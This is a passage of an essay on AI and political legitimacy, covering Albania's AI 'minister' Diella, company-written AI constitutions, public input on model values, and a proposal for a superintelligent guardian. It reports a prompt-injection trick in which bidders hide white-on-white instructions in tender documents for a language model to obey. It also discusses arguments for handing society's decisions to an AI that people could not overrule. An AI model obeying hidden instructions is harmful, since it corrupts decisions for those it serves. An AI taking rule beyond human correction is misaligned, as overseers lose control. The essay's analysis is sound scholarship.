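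The Constitutional Court rejected the case without deciding whether a government may appoint an AI as a minister. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) printed the announcement, in which the court rejected three possible grounds for hearing the case. The court can review general rules, but these provisions applied only to Rama. It can settle disputes between state bodies about their powers, but the 39 members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It can also rule on whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that there was no actual office-holder whose eligibility it could examine, whatever the decrees called Diella.

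The court published its full reasons on 9 November. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality and can't act independently. The court reasoned that the constitution and the law assign public powers to specific bodies and officials, and that using a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. An official who uses AI therefore remains responsible for the result. The court also wanted a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional (2026).

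Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have considered the substance of the case, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

Under the majority's position, Rama can call a program a minister, and the 39 members can't hold it to the rules for ministers because it isn't one. The dissenters were right to worry about this, since the title may mislead people about who is making decisions. But the ruling also removes most of the authority the title seemed to give Diella. If an official signs a contract because Diella picked the winner, the official has made the decision.

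### No cousins and no bribes

The argument for using software in procurement is better than the publicity around Diella. Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. An official judging bids may owe her job to one bidder's uncle and live next door to another bidder. She can take a bribe, and people can threaten her if she refuses. Software has no relatives and needs no money, and it can apply the same criteria to the last bid of the day as to the first. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, thinks that if Diella could help to reduce corruption it is "worth exploring", according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*

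Somebody still has to write the criteria. Suppose a hospital wants ambulances. Firm A offers to deliver them in twelve months for €1 million, and firm B in six months for €1.2 million. The better offer on each criterion gets 100 points and the other gets proportionally fewer, so A scores 100 on price and 50 on speed, while B scores 83 on price and 100 on speed. If price counts for 80 per cent and speed for 20, A wins by 90 points to 87. If price counts for 70 per cent and speed for 30, B wins by 88 to 85. The software would apply either rule impartially. But an official with a cousin at firm B could favour it without interfering in the judging, if he can choose the weights and has a fair idea who will bid.

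*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) argues that AI makes it practical for governments to write much more specific rules, which can shift power from the officials who apply rules to the people who design them. In Albania the designers work at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, and it reports directly to the prime minister. Rama joked that Diella "is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father", an unfortunate joke in a country worried about family connections. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI's managers were rigging tenders.

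Bidders can cheat too. Engel describes how someone can hide an instruction in a document as white text on a white background, which a language model will read but a human supervisor won't notice. A firm might win a contract this way without bribing anybody.

Moving discretion to the designers may still be an improvement. A corrupt official can favour a friend with a phone call that leaves no trace. If the state publishes the weights before firms bid and records every change to them, a reporter has one document to check instead of thousands of private conversations. Much of the benefit would come from publishing the rules in advance, and human clerks could follow published rules too. Software makes it harder for a clerk to quietly depart from the rules, but it also applies a bad rule to every tender at once.

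Rama has also said that the government is delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. This is more reassuring legally, but it weakens the case for Diella, because an official who can overrule its recommendation can do so to favor a relative.

### What a parliament hands to a central bank

Democracies already give a good deal of power to people nobody elected. Engel explains that German constitutional law justifies this by tracing an official's right to decide back to the voters through a chain of decisions. Voters elect a parliament, which passes statutes authorising interference with people's freedom or property and chooses the government to which officials owe their posts.

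The Bank of England is one example of such an arrangement. An Act of 1998 requires the bank to keep prices stable, which the Treasury currently defines as inflation of 2 per cent. A committee of nine sets interest rates to meet that target. Parliament gave up this power partly because ministers are tempted to cut rates before an election. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate in this way only when they can state a clear goal, and should keep the big choices about values and about who gains and loses.

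Parliament also oversees the bank. The committee publishes its votes, and members of parliament question the governor. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. Andrew Bailey wrote several in 2022, when inflation reached 11 per cent. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can give the bank orders on interest rates, but these lapse unless Parliament approves them. The bank can remove an unfit committee member if the Chancellor consents, and Parliament can repeal the whole Act.

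An AI system could meet some of these conditions, a few of them better than a central banker can. A parliament could define its task narrowly by statute, which the Albanian decrees didn't do. Engineers could test it on thousands of old tenders before it judged a real one, and no comparable test exists for a future central bank governor. It could also keep a complete record of its scores. But Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in 1984 that legislators rarely inspect agencies systematically and mostly wait for people to complain. A losing bidder can alert them to a problem only if she can find out how the system scored her bid.

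A language model is less certain to follow its instructions. Engel describes an experiment that gave four models dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. The models gave different answers, and the researchers then told them which moral principles to apply. Google's Gemini mostly adapted, Meta's Llama hardly changed, and Anthropic's Claude was difficult to move towards a decision based on the greatest total benefit. Buying ambulances is not much like this, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a parliament that wanted to delegate to a model would need to check that the model was applying the parliament's priorities, not those a private company had trained into it.

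Taking the power back depends on the state keeping enough people who know how to run a tender. If ministries let their procurement staff go, parliament would still have the right to end the arrangement, and someone could switch the system off, but nobody would be left to do the work.

Diella also lacks the independence that makes a central bank useful. Ministers can't adjust a central bank's decisions from week to week, which protects interest rates from them. Diella could protect tenders in the same way only if ministers couldn't adjust it, but the decrees put Rama in charge of running it. The system is a poor safeguard against his own government if he controls it, and it seems unfair to hold him responsible for each contract if he doesn't. The British solution is for politicians to set the goal in public and leave the daily decisions to someone else. Albania could similarly give the system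 to an independent procurement body with its own statute, whose members would answer to parliament for how they used it.

### Whom would the police arrest?

Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

Responsibility is clearer when the minister is human. Two months after Diella joined the cabinet, prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of breaking the rules on equal treatment in public tenders, and a special court suspended her from office. Rama challenged the suspension, but the challenge failed in February 2026 when the Constitutional Court split four to four, according to JavaNews' *Vendimmarrja e çështjes Balluku, çfarë thuhet në njoftimin e plotë* (2026). The judges did agree that ministers can be held legally responsible for breaking the law. Whether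 or not Balluku broke the rules, prosecutors had a person to accuse, and she could defend herself.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An AI system could do part of this by writing every losing bidder an explanation within seconds, but the explanation might not match what produced the score. People also give false accounts of their reasons, but an official who misleads a parliamentary committee risks her career, so she has a motive to be careful.

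Blame is harder to assign. Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime nobody could have predicted or controlled, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the weapon, because it can't be meaningfully punished. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. An AI that awarded contracts in ways its makers couldn't foresee might create one too.

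But people can agree in advance to answer for things they don't do themselves. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down, although most of the decisions weren't his. Software doesn't need to feel ashamed if a person has accepted responsibility for what it does and has enough knowledge and power to stop it. An official with neither would only be there to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A procurement officer who had to approve 200 recommendations a day could easily become one, much like the managers who could accept all of RealPage's rents at once but had to justify each rejection.

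The decrees make Rama responsible for running Diella, but ABC Color notes that the government never named anyone as legally responsible for its decisions. Rama is also a poor choice for that responsibility. Parliament can punish a prime minister by bringing down the government, but his party has an absolute majority, and few members would vote to do that over a bad purchase such as an overpriced ambulance. A named official with the time and authority to reject Diella's recommendations would be easier to question and replace.

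Dismissing Diella would be easy, but the threat of dismissal won't make it choose better bids. Retraining might correct a fault in Diella more reliably than a warning would correct a person. If the fault was in the criteria, though, dismissing Diella would leave the people who wrote them in their jobs, and they might well be asked to build its successor.

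## The developer's rulebook: companies that write an AI's values

Albania's government chose Diella's title and tasks, but nobody in Albania chose the values of its language model. Before a company releases a model, its staff decide what the model should refuse to do, how it should discuss abortion, and whom it should obey when two people give it conflicting instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes these decisions in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its own in the Model Spec. Hundreds of millions of people use the two companies' models, and no legislature has approved either document.

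### How a principle becomes a habit

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. At that stage it might continue a question about gun control in the style of a senator or a comedian. Developers then train it further to answer the way they want.

Anthropic published one method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Suppose one principle is to answer political questions even-handedly. The model answers thousands of questions, criticises each answer against the principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces two answers to each question, and an AI model picks the one that fits the principle better. The developers use these choices to train a scoring system, then adjust the model until its answers score well. The trained model tends to give even-handed answers even when nobody shows it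 the principle.

Anthropic has since changed the method considerably and now uses the constitution at several stages of training. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) explains that such a document matters more as a guide for creating and grading training data than as a set of instructions to the model. Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution but was speaking only for himself, thinks it may be more like a guide to raising a child than a law the model looks up.

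The training doesn't always work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Both documents therefore describe the behavior the company intends, which may differ from what a user gets.

### What the companies wrote

Anthropic and OpenAI want much the same thing from their models on politics. Anthropic's default, set out in *Claude's Constitution*, is for Claude to give balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and keep its political opinions private, as most professionals do with the public. OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, and it promises never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective. Businesses that build products on these models get more freedom.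 Anthropic, for example, lets a debate-practice website turn off the default of balance.

Both companies also claim to respect users' autonomy. Anthropic treats influence as suspect if the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if the user would be upset to find out. It also worries about people depending on AI without good reason to trust it. OpenAI puts more weight on letting people make their own choices. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, its model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI explains that if its models obeyed only instructions the company thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

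Anthropic points out that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could do their work instead. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is gained through a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can check it, and whether its holder acts openly. OpenAI's main answer to concentrated power is to give more people access to AI and a chance to help shape it.

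The companies keep the power to amend these documents. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and a group from many departments approves the final text. Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways, and where people disagree about safety, it gives its own "official processes" the final say. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. Outsiders can send comments to either company, but they can't block an amendment.

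### Governing the people who ask

Lazar argues that the real target of "aligning" a model is the person using it, although the term suggests that developers are controlling only the model. When a developer trains a chatbot to refuse to give a recipe for nerve gas, it is mostly worried about what some user would do with the recipe. The developer has removed an option from every user, which is pre-emptive power, like the boundary Meta coded around each avatar in its virtual world.

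Anthropic's reasoning supports this reading. Because many people with different intentions send the same message, Anthropic wants Claude to imagine 1,000 of them and choose the best answer for the whole group. Anthropic compares this choice to a policy. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, which leaves the other 999,999 without one. That may well be the right choice, but it is the kind a legislator makes. Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026) calls the document a constitution for "a privately governed polity of one AI system". On Lazar's view, the polity is much larger because it includes everyone who uses the system.

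Declining to help people isn't normally a way of governing them, though. A bookshop that refuses to stock a novel isn't governing its customers. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sensibly argues that the people who choose a model's norms could in principle coerce its users through them, but that whether they do depends on background conditions. One such condition is surely whether users have alternatives. A novelist whose chatbot won't write a torture scene can write it herself or try another company's model. A job applicant has no similar option if every large employer screens applications with the same model.

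If these companies govern, good values aren't enough. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) criticises the assumption that ethical principles for AI need only ensure that people use it for acceptable goals. Such principles answer only the "what" question. Lazar also calls it "unsustainable" for engineers at private firms to decide how vast populations are governed. A developer with excellent values is in the same position as the careful investor who had no right to run a friend's finances.

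### What the developers can say for themselves

The companies' best argument for writing an AI's values is that somebody has to choose them. OpenAI points out that intelligence is enough to solve a maths problem but not to settle how to trade one value against another. A developer who gave its model only the rule "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to decide which requests to refuse, and nobody could debate where the line should be. Thaler and Sunstein made a similar point about pension defaults. This is a good reason to have a rulebook, but it doesn't entitle the companies to write it, any more than the need for a tax rate entitles a bank to set one.

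Customers can also switch to another model, and they can change much of a model's behaviour without switching. Most of OpenAI's rules, for example, are defaults that users or developers can override. This is a strong defence of company-written rules on things like tone and length, and a fairly strong one when a person is choosing between several apps at home. It is weaker when an employer or a ministry picks the model for them. Customers also have few companies to switch to, because training a leading model is so expensive, and rivals may adopt the same rule.

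Publishing the constitution also helps. Carlsmith argues that it lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour and choose a model accordingly. Someone who thinks Claude is too cautious about medicine can find the relevant passage and complain about it, which nobody could do with the ranking in X's feed. But Anthropic prefers good judgement to strict rules, so a reader often can't predict Claude's answer from the text. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some of the company's specialised models.

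Both companies admit to interests of their own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and Anthropic accepts that commercial incentives might affect which traits it encourages. A legislator with a stake in a bill would also have to declare it, but voters could then remove her. Anthropic's promise that Claude will refuse to help even Anthropic seize power offers some protection against a rogue executive who bypasses the rules, but less against the company as a whole, which can amend them. Outsiders would then have to notice the change and object strongly enough to get it reversed.

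### Reasons that everyone could accept

If users can't choose a model's values together, perhaps a developer can find values that none of them could reasonably object to. John Rawls proposed something like this for states in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought intelligent people of good will would always disagree about religion and the good life, because the evidence is hard to weigh and their experiences differ. An atheist shouldn't have to live under laws justified only by Catholic doctrine, nor a Catholic under laws justified only by atheism. Rawls concluded that political power is legitimate only when its use fits a constitution whose essential parts all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Citizens should justify those parts with public reasons, which draw on shared political values such as equal liberty, on common sense and on uncontroversial science.

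Rawls's idea suits a chatbot that answers both Catholics and atheists. Anthropic comes close to it when it says it wants to make value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Some of its rules would easily pass Rawls's test, such as those against helping to kill thousands of people or rig an election, because no reasonable citizen needs that help.

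Rawls meant this test for what he called the basic structure of society, the way its main institutions fit together and distribute rights and opportunities. Courts and property law belong to it because they affect people's prospects from birth and nobody can really avoid them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in "Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence" (2022) that some AI systems now belong to it too. Software helps determine who gets a loan, a job or bail. Gabriel thinks that when an AI system shapes how a major institution works, principles of justice apply to the system as well as to the institution. A chatbot that most people relied on for legal advice and election news would probably qualify, unlike one that people use only to write birthday poems.

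Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reason may work for systems of this kind, but they think it can't settle most design questions. Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its designers have to decide how many harmless people it may wrongly flag to catch one more dangerous person. Citizens who agree about equality and public safety can still disagree about that number, because they weigh the harms of prison and crime differently.

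Chatbots raise many questions like this. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to open a common type of door lock without a key. Ten are burglars, and the rest have locked themselves out or are curious. Refusing sends thousands of honest people to a locksmith, while answering makes up to ten burglaries easier. Everyone can accept that security and access to information both matter, but reasonable people could still disagree about what the chatbot should do. Some would answer, some would refuse, and some would answer if the group included ten burglars but refuse if it included a hundred.

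Gabriel's argument doesn't remove this difficulty. Taxation is part of how a society distributes advantages, but Rawls didn't expect public reason to produce a tax rate. If a model belongs to the basic structure, its developer owes the public a justification in terms they share, and some rules, such as one that made the model favour a particular religion, will fail that test. But many possible rulebooks would pass, and someone would still need the authority to choose among them.

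### Asking the public

Anthropic made an early attempt to share that choice in 2023. Its paper *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. They voted online on short proposed rules and could add their own, producing over 1,100 statements and about 38,000 votes. The researchers kept the statements that had support across groups with different opinions, merged similar ones and reworded them for training.

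About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on language and maths, and the public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

The experiment showed that ordinary people can write rules that work in training. But the method discarded statements that divided the participants, such as one about giving priority to marginalised communities. A society most needs an authorised decision on such divisive questions, and leaving them out let the developer or the model settle them. Anthropic was also free to reject all the participants' rules. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution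 for Claude 3.

In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, compared their answers with the Model Spec and adopted some of the changes they suggested. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. One discussion, about how mentors help people resist pressure, led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returns a brief reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misbehaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though pausing to use the tool may have helped as much as the reminder.

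That advice is useful, but advisers don't authorise anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation were sceptical about a similar meeting between religious groups and the two companies. Scientific American compared Anthropic's consultations with an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV argued against imposing algorithmic power from above, opaquely and unilaterally. Anthropic was open about these talks, but it chose the guests and will decide what to do with their suggestions.

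### A hundred citizens and three constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes letting the public choose AI constitutions through a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of briefings, the council would choose three from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could sell models to the federal government only if it had trained them on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the submissions and test models trained on them. If AI changed so much that a constitution no longer worked, the center could call the council back and suggest amendments.

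This is much closer to authorisation than a survey is, since the developer can't ignore the result and keep the contract. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the approved models too, which would spread the council's influence. Companies could still refuse to take part and sell to everyone else on their own terms. The next council could replace the constitutions, and presumably Congress could abolish the arrangement. Frazier's short sketch doesn't settle whether a president who disliked a constitution could stop buying models trained on it.

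A hundred people chosen by lot don't automatically speak for everyone else, any more than the 200 residents who approved a statement about a road. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so each adult would have about one chance in 2.7 million of serving in any term. Over 60 years of adult life, that comes to about one in 90,000, so hardly anyone would have a say even though everyone has an equal chance. A council set up by statute would have a better claim to speak for the public, because voters could change it through the people they elect.

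The outcome would also depend heavily on who prepares the choices. The council selects constitutions but doesn't draft them, and experts from government and industry would prepare the briefings. If the leading companies submitted three documents that agreed on the important points, the council would have little to decide. The signature route guards against this, provided a citizens' group can afford to test its draft on a real model.

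### Meta's court

Several companies might prefer to set up an independent body of their own. Meta did this with the Oversight Board, which began hearing users' appeals in 2020 and publishes its reasons. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts but treats its policy advice as non-binding. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to making it indefinite, a penalty that didn't exist in the company's rules. Facebook then changed the suspension to two years.

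Rose (2026), a former Meta employee, calls the board a "vital proof of concept" in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. Rose has a point about procedure, because a user who gets a reasoned decision from outsiders is better off than one who gets an automatic email. But in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. It could still judge posts under the new rules but could not restore the old ones.

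Like Lazar, Abiri thinks better procedure wouldn't fix this (*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, 2026). People accept a court partly because it applies law they can regard as their own, made by institutions that speak for them. Meta's board applies Meta's rules, and an appeals panel for chatbot users would have the same problem if it applied a constitution the developer had written and could rewrite.

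Abiri suggests three principles for closing the gap. "Integration" means making important rules in institutions a community already treats as authoritative, such as a legislature or a regulator. "Familiarity" means publishing rules and reasons in forms people can learn to use, with a record of every change. "Contestation" means that someone affected by a decision can get a prompt, impartial review with the power to correct it. Under what Abiri calls public constitutional AI, a public body would adopt the constitution, publish its reasons and renew it through public procedures, and developers would train their models on that constitution.

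In the door lock example, this would let a locksmith find the rule on locks, see who adopted it and why, and petition for an exception. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide much of the familiarity, but they can't provide integration alone, however carefully they write.

### Should the state write the values?

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, people's belief that power is rightful. This makes the argument easier to test, but it creates a problem when the community's recognised authority is a dictatorship. Abiri cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that respondents in China considered policies more legitimate if the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This was also true of online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require AI services offered to the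 public to uphold "core socialist values". The state published these rules through a recognised authority, and many citizens may accept them. But the people subject to the rules can't vote out the officials who wrote them, and a chatbot that obeys the rules won't help anyone argue for that right.

Abiri's fuller account requires credible public authorship, which censorship of this kind would lack. So rules aren't legitimate just because of where officials make them. Citizens also need an equal say in who makes the rules and the freedom to criticise them.

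Elected governments have better authority, but they have a conflict of interest when a chatbot answers questions about them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. Governments may set conditions on what they buy. But an order like this uses the same means as Frazier's council and lets one politician define neutrality, which the next president could define the opposite way. If a president could define neutrality for every chatbot in the country, that would raise the same problem as a ministry ranking the news.

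Private rulebooks are some protection against that. Anthropic wants Claude to care about checks on power even where the law no longer requires them. This would be welcome under a government that had postponed elections indefinitely, but in a working democracy a company's model might treat an ordinary law as a threat to those checks. Anthropic limits the risk by telling Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining a task over more drastic action. Refusals are also more acceptable if customers can switch to another company.

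It seems best for legislators to decide matters that don't require them to choose people's opinions for them. They could ban hidden loyalties in models, make developers publish their rulebooks and any amendments, and give people an independent appeal when a model affects their job or benefits. They could also settle some hard trade-offs about danger, as they already do for medicines and explosives. Developers could keep offering different answers about politics and morals, as newspapers do, as long as no single developer became the source for nearly everyone.

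Even a good American law of this kind would leave out most of the world's users. Abiri suggests that national or city institutions could write basic rules for a model, with local additions elsewhere. Albania's parliament could set terms for any model its ministries buy, but a country of fewer than three million people has little power to make an American company retrain a model.

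## The proposed guardian: a superintelligence that sets society's direction

Abiri wants a public body to write an AI's values. A more radical proposal would let the AI work out the right values for itself and then decide society's largest questions. This AI would be a superintelligence, one that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for such a guardian. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein. He argues that developers can train an AI to be compassionate and honest, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. A superintelligence would also be better at hard practical questions, such as how to stop a small group with new weapons from threatening everyone, and it could respond to a threat before a cabinet could meet. People spend little time working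 out what is right and often ignore the answer when they don't like it. Adelstein also points out that voters in a representative democracy already hand most decisions to somebody else.

The proposal requires strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing other aims. The AI would also have to be better at philosophy than the best humans and have stable preferences, yet still change its mind when given a good argument. It would start with something less important, such as running a company. People would then consult it on big decisions for a while before leaving those decisions to it.

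Suppose all of this succeeds, and the guardian (political theorists' term for a ruler of this kind) sets Britain's retirement age, immigration rules and energy policy. It is wiser than any government and wants nothing for itself, and the country is plainly doing better, but the guardian might still have no right to rule.

### Plato's navigator and Brennan's exam

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one trained navigator as a stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to govern instead, after decades of study and practical work in junior posts. They would own no property, so they couldn't rule for profit.

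The AI that Bentham's Bulldog imagines would choose society's goals as well as pursue them. Plato's philosophers would do the same, because Plato thought only they knew what was good. A navigator, by contrast, normally takes passengers where they want to go, and a central bank pursues a target that politicians set.

Jason Brennan, an American philosopher, defended a milder version, usually called "epistocracy" or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). Brennan thinks most citizens either ignore politics or follow it like football fans. He argues that people are entitled to competent voters, just as a defendant is entitled to a jury that considers the evidence. He discusses an exam for voters and extra votes for the well informed. Under another scheme, everyone votes and takes a short test, and statisticians estimate what the public would have chosen if it had known more.

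Any such exam would probably favour the rich and well educated, and it would mark those who failed as second-class citizens. An AI guardian wouldn't rank any citizen above another. Kolodny's worry about being subordinate to another individual is also much weaker if no individual controls the AI. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* similarly argues that the popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI.

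### What is left of Dahl's critique

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the classic modern case against guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He thought guardians would have to know which ends were right, want to pursue them, and know how to achieve them. No group of people has ever met all three requirements, and power tempts even those who start with good intentions. Dahl had argued in 1985 that decisions about nuclear weapons had largely passed to specialists, whose deep knowledge of missiles didn't make them experts on how many deaths a policy was worth risking.

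If we grant that the AI is competent and good, most of this no longer applies. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes the same point about the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardian could have.

Part of Dahl's critique still applies even if the rulers are good. He distinguishes delegating a decision from giving up control. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can still refuse the next operation, but people could not overrule a guardian. Another problem is who would choose the guardian if people are too ignorant to govern themselves. A defender can answer that patients choose good surgeons without knowing how to operate. But patients can compare surgeons' records and ask for a second opinion, and it is unclear who could give a second opinion on a superintelligence.

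Dahl also thought that people become responsible by governing themselves. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues similarly that whole peoples need chances to build a record of moral achievement together. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, after hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions against it. If a guardian had banned the trade in 1707, the British could not have been proud of ending it. But the earlier ban would still have been better, because nobody on a slave ship in 1750 should have had to suffer so that the British could improve themselves. Collective achievement is a good reason to let people make their own mistakes only when those mistakes aren't terrible.

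### When to obey someone who knows better

Joseph Raz's service conception gives a more precise test for when someone should follow another's judgement. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may not care about toys, but she wants the marina to run well, and she will probably do better at this by following the board's rules than by inventing her own. Raz's main condition is that she acts better on the reasons she already has by following the authority than by relying on her own judgement. The board must also base its rules mainly on those reasons. Its rule then replaces her own weighing of them, so she isn't supposed to reconsider the ban whenever she sees an inflatable toy.

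Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that this protects autonomy, because people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. Even if an AI could predict which husband would make Emily happiest, it shouldn't choose one for her.

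The service conception favours the AI on many other subjects. If it sets the safe level of lead in drinking water more accurately than any ministry, Emily does better by relying on it, and her life is no worse because somebody else picked the number. She needn't have consented either. According to Kirby, Raz thinks consent can at most make the difference for an authority that already almost passes the test.

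The large questions are harder because something like Raz's independence condition, which he states for individuals, seems to hold for communities too. Whether Wales should spend money on keeping the Welsh language alive depends heavily on what the Welsh want their country to be, so a guardian couldn't find the correct answer for them. What they want has no bearing on whether a Welsh dam is about to burst. Most political decisions, such as setting the retirement age, depend partly on forecasts and partly on what people owe each other.

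A legitimate authority must also be recognisable as one. Kirby quotes Raz's remark that "to exist authorities must be knowable". People could check a guardian's flood warnings within days, but a plan for the next century would be much harder to check. Kirby thinks Raz is inconsistent about whether people must have good grounds for believing in an authority. If they needn't, they could be bound to obey a guardian they had good reason to distrust, and Raz could no longer say that obeying is a way of using one's own judgement. Placani adds that people may be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves, in which case they can't tell whether the independence condition is met.

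Even where the AI passes, it isn't obvious that people should stop thinking for themselves. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that obeying the state out of habit, but breaking the habit when necessary, would probably produce better results than full deference. People with this habit would evacuate a city when the guardian told them to but refuse an order that seemed monstrous. If the guardian were always right, the habit would sometimes lead them to refuse its best ideas. But they would need to be very sure it was always right before giving up the ability to refuse.

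### "What makes you boss?"

Some of Raz's critics think that serving people well isn't enough to give someone a right to rule. *The Role of Authority* argues that being able to play an authority's role doesn't by itself give anyone authority. For example, a visitor who would chair a yacht club's meetings better than the chairman still has no authority to chair them.

David Estlund makes the best-known argument of this kind in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. But he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that the experts should be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund requires political authority to be justified in a way that all reasonable people can accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

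People would disagree about an AI's wisdom too. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example, though for a different purpose. On one theory of population ethics, the best future has the greatest total happiness, even if each life is only slightly happy. On another, adding a life is good only if that life is happy enough. The best future under the first theory could be worse than nothing under the second. If a guardian chose one of these theories, someone who held the other could admire its knowledge of physics and still reasonably doubt its ethical judgment.

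An outcome theorist can reply that Estlund's question matters less to people who will die under the worse government. Suppose the guardian would save 100,000 lives a year that Parliament would lose. Arneson, who ties the right to rule to its results, would presumably say that saving those lives gives the guardian that right. *The Perfect Politician* (2024) concludes that, on leading views in political philosophy, democracy may become obsolete if AI can secure better outcomes.

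Estlund's own theory partly supports the outcome theorist. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund thinks the passenger is under her authority even if he refuses to accept it, because refusing is wrong. It might also be wrong to reject a ruler who would save 100,000 people. But the flight attendant's authority covers only the emergency, not the passenger's choice of career. Parliament could also save many of those people by passing the AI's advice into law. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* suggests that illegitimate coercion is a more promising objection to rule by experts than illegitimate authority, and an adviser doesn't coerce anyone if everyone can ignore its advice.

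The outcome argument for a guardian therefore depends on showing that advice would fail. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore unwelcome moral advice, which is quite plausible. If ignoring it would be catastrophic, someone who judges only by outcomes should, to be consistent, prefer the guardian. Someone who shares Estlund's view can still say that people had the right to ignore the advice, even though they decided badly.

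### Nora's husband

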